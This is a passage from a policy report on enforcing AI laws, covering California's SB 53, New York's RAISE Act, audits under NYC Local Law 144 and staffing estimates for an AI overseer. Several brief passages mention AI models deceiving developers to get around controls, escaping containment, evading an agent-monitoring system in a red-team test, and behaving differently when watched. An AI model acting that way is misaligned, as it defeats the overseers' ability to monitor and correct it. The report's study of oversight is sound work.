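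### State laws and a lawsuit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

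SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, so the state will mostly learn of violations from the developer, a whistleblower or the news. It also defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

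New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office for large AI developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That office may eventually give New York something closer to regular oversight.

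Under Becker's condition, the fines in both laws are far too small to deter a large developer by themselves. If a developer saved $30 million by ignoring its own safety plan, fines would deter it only if the state could prove more than 30 separate violations at $1 million each, even if punishment were certain. Publicity, lost customers and lawsuits may matter more, and the laws could strengthen all three by forcing developers to put their promises in writing.

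On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The case shows that a state can act without an inspectorate once the harm is public. California filed the suit four months after the attack, while the European Commission was still asking questions about it.

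Lawsuits reach only the developers whose weak safeguards have visibly failed. If ten developers each save $20 million by skimping on containment, and one has an escape that leads to a lawsuit, each had a 10% chance of being sued. The suit would therefore have to cost more than $200 million to make skimping unprofitable. An inspector could in principle find all ten before anything escaped. A lawsuit might also lead a developer to hide its next incident, particularly if the developer believes that disclosure led to the suit against OpenAI.

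### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the clearest test so far of AI oversight where there are many deployers. An employer that uses software to screen applicants for a job or employees for promotion must have an independent auditor check the software every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants in advance that it uses the software. The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio. If the software selects 10% of men and 7% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7.

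In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13.

This may not be mass disobedience, because the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The share of covered employers posting audits as required was about 5% if all 391 used such software, and 100% if only the 18 that posted audits did. The employers' websites alone don't show which is the case, a condition Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

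Nearly all the audits that employers had posted showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable results in American discrimination cases. The software may have been that fair. But employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't cover their software, or preferred risking a small fine to publishing evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. If so, the employers with the most biased software are the least likely to publish the audits that the law was meant to make public.

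The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. A December 2025 audit by New York's State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring software in roughly two years. Some complaints may have been lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, three-quarters never reached the department.

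A better telephone line would probably not have solved the problem. Applicants are supposed to report violations, but they often cannot tell that software rejected them unless the employer has told them, and an employer that breaks the law may well not have done so.

The Comptroller's audit also provides a rare estimate of an AI overseer's detection rate. The department had reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. If all 17 were real violations, the department had detected about 6% of them. The true rate may be higher, because the auditors could not always know whether a company's software fell under the law. If only half were real, the rate would be about 12%.

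To see what this means for deterrence, suppose 5,000 employers use software that the law covers, and the department reviews 32 of them a year, or 0.64%. With a detection rate of 6%, a violator's chance of getting caught in a year is about 0.04%, or roughly one in 2,600. If an audit costs $20,000, the penalty for skipping it would have to exceed about $52 million to deter violations. The law allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used unaudited software on 250 days could therefore owe at most about $374,000 for the missing audit.

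Even with perfect detection, a coverage rate of 0.64% would still require a penalty of about $3.1 million. The department would instead have to review more than 5% of employers each year, or about 270, find every violation and impose the maximum fine each time. That number of reviews is reasonable, since each can begin with a look at a website. The Comptroller's auditors seem to have found much more than the department did by examining the same companies more carefully, so better training might be a cheap first step.

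New York City hardly inspected anyone under Local Law 144 and left employers to decide whether the law applied to them, so low compliance is about what Becker's condition would predict. The law's record therefore cannot show that oversight of deployers fails when a regulator makes a serious effort to enforce it. The count by Wright and colleagues, in which 4.6% of employers had posted audits, provides a baseline. If the city began to review and fine employers regularly, a second survey of about 391 employers would be large enough to detect a rise to 10%. To learn whether employers without posted audits were breaking the law, the city would also have to ask a random sample of them what software they use and how much weight they give it.

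## Estimates of the staff, skills and inspection plan an AI overseer would need

Estimates of how many people an AI overseer needs range from 53 extra posts for a single task to several hundred staff for the whole job. Most are based on staffing at other regulators. A calculation based on the audits themselves gives a similar estimate for frontier developers, but the estimate for deployers depends heavily on the size of the fines.

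### Published estimates

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the EU AI Act, called for more than 200 staff in two units of the AI Office by the end of 2025 (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). One unit deals with regulation and compliance, the other with the safety of the most advanced models. When he wrote, the whole office had about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on the Act.

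Voss arrived at the number by comparison. The Commission had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, and the British institute already had more than 150, although it had no law to enforce. These are reasonable political arguments, but they are little help in estimating the workload, since supervising online platforms may have little in common with testing AI models. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the office's two units employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring them to just over half of Voss's figure.

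A report by Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph gives the reason, that planned staffing and budgets looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but not how Pour Demain calculated the figure. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number by the same year. They were probably repeating the same estimate, which adds political support but no new evidence.

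The European Commission's estimate covers a much narrower job, supervising the AI systems that the AI Omnibus added to the AI Office's duties. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments, put the need at 53 full-time posts, 15 of which the Commission could fill by moving existing staff. It estimated that national authorities would need 117 posts in total for the same work, or about four per country. If these estimates are right, centralising the work would take less than half as many staff, but the Commission had an interest in that conclusion because it was asking for the powers.

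Subtracting the 15 from the 53 leaves 38, the number of extra staff the Commission announced in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they would monitor AI companies "from the new firms to the American and Chinese tech titans". If these are the same 38 posts, most of the new staff will work on the Omnibus tasks, and the team that evaluates frontier models will grow by much less than the announcement suggested.

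Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, took a more systematic approach. They studied nine systems of auditing in risky industries, mostly American, and scaled the public staff in several of them to an American advanced AI industry worth $25 billion a year:

| Industry | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
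| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Securities | 30 | under 30 | 0–20% |
| Company accounts | under 30 | under 30 | 70–90% |

Public bodies need few staff where private auditors do most of the auditing, as with company accounts, and many where officials examine the product themselves. Stein and colleagues think officials should examine advanced AI themselves for now, because the possible harm is severe, the risks are uncertain and much of the evidence is sensitive. They conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff.

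This method cannot give an estimate much more precise than "hundreds". The largest figure comes from multiplying a team of 40 people by between 31 and 50, which implies that the industry the team oversees is worth only $0.5–0.8 billion. A few more or fewer people in that team would change the result by hundreds. Because the method scales by revenue, the estimate also doubles whenever the industry's sales double, even if the same ten companies are still building the models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry does not necessarily track the demand for audits, and call their figures rough.

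### Regulators with inspectors on site

Regulators of large, dangerous or complicated sites are another benchmark. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They work there full time, walking through the plant, reading its maintenance records and watching its staff at work. Specialists visit from regional offices for jobs such as checking security. The NRC limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its budget.

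Large banks have far more examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and is funded mainly by fees it charges them, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Ten frontier developers would have 20 resident inspectors at the NRC's minimum for a nuclear plant, and 650 at JPMorgan's level. But JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, or 4,000 for each examiner. At that ratio, an AI developer with 8,000 employees would have two examiners, the same as a nuclear plant.

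Permanent inspectors still miss things, and being on site does not help much if they rely on the firm to tell them where the risks are. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident NRC inspectors were at the plant. In 2012, a JPMorgan trading unit in London lost more than $6 billion, and a Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left information about the unit out of some routine reports to examiners.

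The American mine inspectorate, which taxpayers fund, must inspect each underground mine four times a year instead of stationing resident inspectors there. The Labor Department's inspector general found that in fiscal 2006 it missed required inspections at 107 of 731 underground coal mines, partly for lack of staff. Even frequent inspections can miss hazards. Inspectors had cited the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia hundreds of times before an explosion killed 29 miners there in 2010. Managers had been warning workers underground whenever inspectors arrived, which gave them time to hide hazards.

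### Skills, pay and slow hiring

An audit of a frontier developer needs at least four kinds of specialists. Model evaluators design tests and try to break safeguards. Security specialists check whether outsiders could steal a model, or whether the model could get out of its test environment. Forensic examiners compare the developer's claims with its logs, computing records and messages. Nobody made this kind of check on Madoff's trades. Lawyers turn findings into a case that will survive an appeal. For biological weapons and similar risks, the overseer also needs scientists from the relevant fields.

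An AI overseer also needs computers. The European Commission noted that bodies assessing systems built on general-purpose AI will need large clusters of specialised chips, while standard servers are enough for older, rule-based AI.

The EU AI Office has struggled to hire staff. CFG, a European think tank, calls talent "the number one bottleneck" for the office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, reports that recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. It also reports that hiring took several months and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance nationalities. The posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the safety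 unit were still empty, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December.

The office had more than 125 staff at that point and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. In June 2026 the Commission put the number at just over 140. Some of the new hires may have replaced people who left, but the office still seems to have fallen about 20 short of its target. It has attracted some good people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute who joined its safety unit.

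The British government, by contrast, set up its institute outside much of the usual civil service bureaucracy. The institute pays above normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Transformer reported that the institute had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and that at least two people had left the AI Office to join it that year. The institute's work may also be more attractive, because its researchers can concentrate on testing models, while the AI Office has well over a hundred legal tasks to carry out.

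National authorities in the EU, which will oversee most deployers, are probably in a worse position. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paying companies. Zenner added that even countries with money might hesitate to act against AI companies they were investing in.

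### A worked estimate: ten frontier developers

The published estimates do not include the number of audits their staff would carry out. The calculation below uses the number of audits to estimate the staff needed to oversee 10 frontier developers and 10,000 deployers. It is an original illustration, and its inputs are assumptions unless a source is named. Readers can substitute their own.

Some recent work inside AI companies helps estimate the size of an audit. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They had deep access and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. Testing this one important safeguard took six person-weeks. Stein and colleagues assumed that some audits would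 need a larger team, with up to a dozen people collecting evidence on a single threat.

Suppose a full audit looks like this:

| Part of the audit | People | Weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model and its safeguards | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| Security of the model and its test environment | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Checking claims against logs, computing records and interviews | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Legal work and follow-up | 2 | 5 | 10 |
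| Total | 27 | | 110 |

The 72 person-weeks of testing would cover 12 safeguards at METR's rate, or three threats with six people each, half of Stein's upper figure. If each developer releases two major models a year and the overseer audits both, its 20 audits would take 2,200 person-weeks. If each auditor spends 30 weeks a year on audits and the rest on training, building tests and holidays, the overseer needs about 73 auditors. Two residents at each developer bring the number to 93. If managers and support staff make up a fifth of the total, this part of the agency has about 117 people.

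That is fewer than Pour Demain's 160 or Voss's 200 and more than the 71 in the AI Office's two units. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since slightly different assumptions would have given 60 or 250. The calculation is more useful for judging what a given team can do. A safety unit of 40 people, with the same share of managers and support staff, has 960 person-weeks a year for audits. That is enough for fewer than nine full audits, so the unit could not audit every developer even once, and it would have no residents.

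In the earlier example of a provider facing a €300 million fine, an overseer that punished half the violations it found had to find more than 20% of them in a year to deter the provider. With two independent audits, each has to find only about 11%, or 37% if the fine is a third of the maximum. A smaller or less skilled team could probably find 11%. The main reason to employ 117 people is that some violations could cause harm no fine would repair, so the overseer needs to find the problem before the developer releases the model.

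### A worked estimate: ten thousand deployers

Deployers need a different calculation, because the overseer cannot visit them all. Combining Becker's condition with the workload gives the number of inspectors:

$$\text{inspectors} = \frac{N \times w}{W} \times \frac{g/F}{d \times s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of deployers, $w$ the person-weeks per inspection and $W$ the weeks an inspector spends on inspections each year. As before, $g$ is the gain, $F$ the fine, $d$ the detection rate and $s$ the sanction rate. The second fraction is the coverage rate needed for deterrence.

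Suppose a deployer saves €50,000 a year by not checking its software for bias, and the average fine is €1 million. To offset that saving, the yearly chance of punishment has to reach 5%. If an inspection finds half of violations and the overseer punishes half of those it finds, it has to inspect 20% of deployers a year, or 2,000. At three person-weeks per inspection, that takes 200 inspectors. Managers and support staff raise the total to 250, which brings the whole agency to about 367 people.

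More than two-thirds of them work on deployers, which none of the larger published estimates for the AI Office was meant to cover. The total also moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fine for a deployer | €1 million | €5 million to €250,000 | 167 to 1,117 |
| Person-weeks per deployer inspection | 3 | 1 to 6 | 200 to 617 |
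| Sanction rate for deployers | 50% | 90% to 25% | 256 to 617 |
| Detection rate for deployers | 50% | 75% to 25% | 283 to 617 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 2 | 1 to 4 | 321 to 458 |

In the formula, halving the fine has the same effect as halving the detection rate or doubling the length of an inspection. The fine affects the total most because its plausible range is the widest. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for deployers of high-risk systems that break their obligations, but regulators rarely impose the maximum and a small firm could not pay it. In this example, once the average fine falls below €200,000, even inspecting every deployer every year would not deter them.

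A very low detection rate could do as much damage. At the 6% that New York City's department may have achieved with hiring software, the overseer would have to inspect each deployer more than one and a half times a year. Longer inspections might find more, but going from three person-weeks to six doubles the staff time, so it is worthwhile only if the detection rate more than doubles.

The calculation leaves out publicity and risk scores, which could lower the number, and firms' misjudgements of their chances, which would raise it.

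### Turning the numbers into a plan

Twenty developer audits of about four weeks each would keep three teams of 27 busy for most of the year. Having three teams also means that no developer needs to be audited by the same team twice in a row. But releases are not evenly spaced, and if five developers finish a model in the same month, two will have to wait or go without an audit. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare capacity, or a pool of accredited outside experts whom the overseer can call in quickly under pre-agreed contracts.

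Some of the work should be scheduled independently of releases. An audit that always comes just before a launch gives the developer weeks to prepare and does not cover what happens inside the company the rest of the year. The overseer could keep a few of the 110 person-weeks for an unannounced check on a random date, perhaps to verify that the company runs its risky tests in a sealed environment.

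A new overseer would take years to hire the 200 inspectors it needs for deployers. Suppose it hires 50 a year and, optimistically, they are useful at once. In its first year it can make 500 inspections. Spread over all 10,000 deployers, these would cover 5% and deter nobody in the example. If the overseer instead announces that it will inspect only the 2,500 employers that use hiring software, and picks 500 of them at random, each faces the 20% chance of inspection needed for deterrence. The next year it could add another 2,500 deployers, such as lenders, while keeping the same chance of inspection for employers. By the fourth year, all deployers would face that chance.

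The first year's inspections would also measure the violation rate among those employers to within about four percentage points, replacing one of the guesses in the calculation. The overseer should then revise its staffing plan. A legislature that fixed the number of inspectors in advance for ten years would probably get it badly wrong.

### Ways to stretch the staff

**Private auditors.** Stein and colleagues recommend that officials run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings or to dangerous information, and that private auditors do more of the rest under public supervision. Private firms already have experience checking management systems and computer security in other industries. They could also run standard benchmarks, which only require sending the model questions and scoring its answers.

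Private auditors would save the overseer a modest amount of work on frontier developers. If they took over the security work and the checking of claims, the overseer would save 560 person-weeks a year, but rechecking a random fifth of their work would take 112 of those. The net saving is about 15 of the overseer's 73 auditors.

Private auditors could audit every deployer each year, but this would be expensive. If an audit took three person-weeks at €5,000 a week, 10,000 deployers would pay €150 million a year in total. The overseer's 250 staff would cost about €37.5 million at €150,000 each. To justify the extra cost, auditing every deployer yearly would have to prevent much more harm than inspecting one in five.

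Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool, as in Gujarat, can reduce the usual conflict of interest. The problem is worse in one respect in frontier AI, because the few people able to evaluate a model may hope to work for its developer one day. An official evaluator earning $120,000 may have the same hope.

**Whistleblowers.** Tips from employees could reduce the overseer's staffing needs more than private auditors could. If tips alone led the overseer to punish 2% of violating deployers a year, inspections would have to supply only 3 of the 5 percentage points needed for deterrence. The coverage rate could then fall from 20% to 12%, and the staff who inspect deployers from 250 to 150. Handling the tips would take some of the staff saved. Small deployers may have nobody who both understands the software and is willing to report the boss.

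At a frontier developer, hundreds of employees may know whether a safety test took place. They can report to the AI Office through a confidential channel, and Fortune reports that the Commission can also interview company staff during investigations. Interviews are most useful when the investigator knows what to ask, which is another reason to have evaluators and lawyers on the same team.

**Incident reports.** Compulsory reports cost the overseer very little, but a developer will compare the cost of reporting an incident with the cost of hiding it. If admitting an incident would lose the developer €50 million in business, and a hidden incident has a 25% chance of coming to light, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed €200 million. The EU AI Act's ceiling would allow that for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but California's $1 million per violation would be far too low. Reports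 also arrive after something has gone wrong, so inspectors can use them to identify a weak developer but not to replace the audit before a release.

**AI-assisted review.** Software could read a deployer's records and flag the decisions an inspector should examine. If it cut the average inspection from three person-weeks to two, the staff needed to inspect deployers would fall from 250 to 167. In developer audits, the software could search logs far too long for three examiners to read. The overseer would have to check what the software misses, for instance by planting known faults in a sample of records. The best models come from the companies under audit. An overseer that used a developer's model to examine that developer would rely on the firm for evidence in a new way, so it would do better to use a competitor's model or an open one that it runs itself.

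Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law place evaluators inside frontier labs. He also proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A four-week audit would fit easily within that wait.

Residents add 20 people to the 73 auditors, but they may make the auditors much more effective, because a team that arrives knowing which systems changed last month wastes less time. Residents can also see how a model behaves in everyday use inside the company, when nothing indicates to the model or the staff that a test is under way.

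An overseer's access to evidence matters as much as its presence at a company. METR's studies depend on what each company agrees to show it and let it publish. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be true, but a government overseer would need the right to see such evidence and act on it even when the public cannot read it.

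Critics use the word "capture" for two different worries about these evaluators. One is that residents may grow too friendly with the company's staff, which rotation can limit. The other is that rules which large companies ask for tend to protect them from smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, meant this when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026. His criticism is partly justified, since a start-up would find a three-month wait much harder to survive than Anthropic would. An overseer could reduce the problem by requiring residents and full audits only for developers whose models exceed a published level of capability.

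### Who pays, and whether other rules would do better

Industry fees could easily pay for the developer side. At €150,000 per employee, 117 people cost about €17.6 million a year, or €1.8 million per developer. That is less than 0.02% of turnover for a company with sales of €10 billion. Even if the overseer paid each of its 93 auditors and residents €500,000, the total would be about €47 million, which is small by the industry's standards and roughly equal to the AI Office's initial funding. So the pay gap results mainly from civil service pay scales. A finance minister may find it politically impossible to pay an evaluator several times a judge's salary.

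Stein and colleagues favour a mix of fees and public money. Fees protect an overseer from some budget cuts, provided the legislature lets it keep and spend them. But fees can also make the overseer worry about losing a large payer, especially with only ten developers, when each one's fees matter. Setting the total by law and dividing it among the developers would largely remove that worry, because the overseer's income would not fall if one company left or complained.

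Deployers would pay an average fee of €3,750 a year. A bank would hardly notice this, but a clinic with six employees might notice it, especially as it would also lose staff time during inspections. Charging by size would be fairer but would not solve the whole problem, because a small firm needs nearly as long as a large one to work out whether the rules apply to it.

Some politicians would rather rely on liability, which lets people sue over harm and needs no inspectors. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Voss, who was in charge of a proposed AI liability directive in the European Parliament, complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission had neglected liability, and other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act. Voss was also unhappy with the Act's enforcement, and evidently does not see liability and enforcement as alternatives.

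Liability works best when victims know who harmed them and the firm can pay, so it is poorly suited to biased hiring software and to catastrophes. But the overseer could leave some cases in between to liability, such as when a faulty system loses a business customer money, because the customer has the evidence and the motive to sue.

Narrower rules would save the most staff. If the law covered only 2,000 of the 10,000 deployers, say those that make the most important decisions about people, the same coverage rate would take 40 inspectors instead of 200. The wording of a rule matters just as much as its scope. An inspector may need weeks to decide whether a bank took "appropriate" steps against bias, but can check in an afternoon whether it tested a named measure on last year's applicants and kept the results. The more specific rule would also make violations much harder to miss, which raises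 the expected penalty just as a larger fine would. However, it is easier to satisfy without making the software any fairer, and legislators would have to update it more often.
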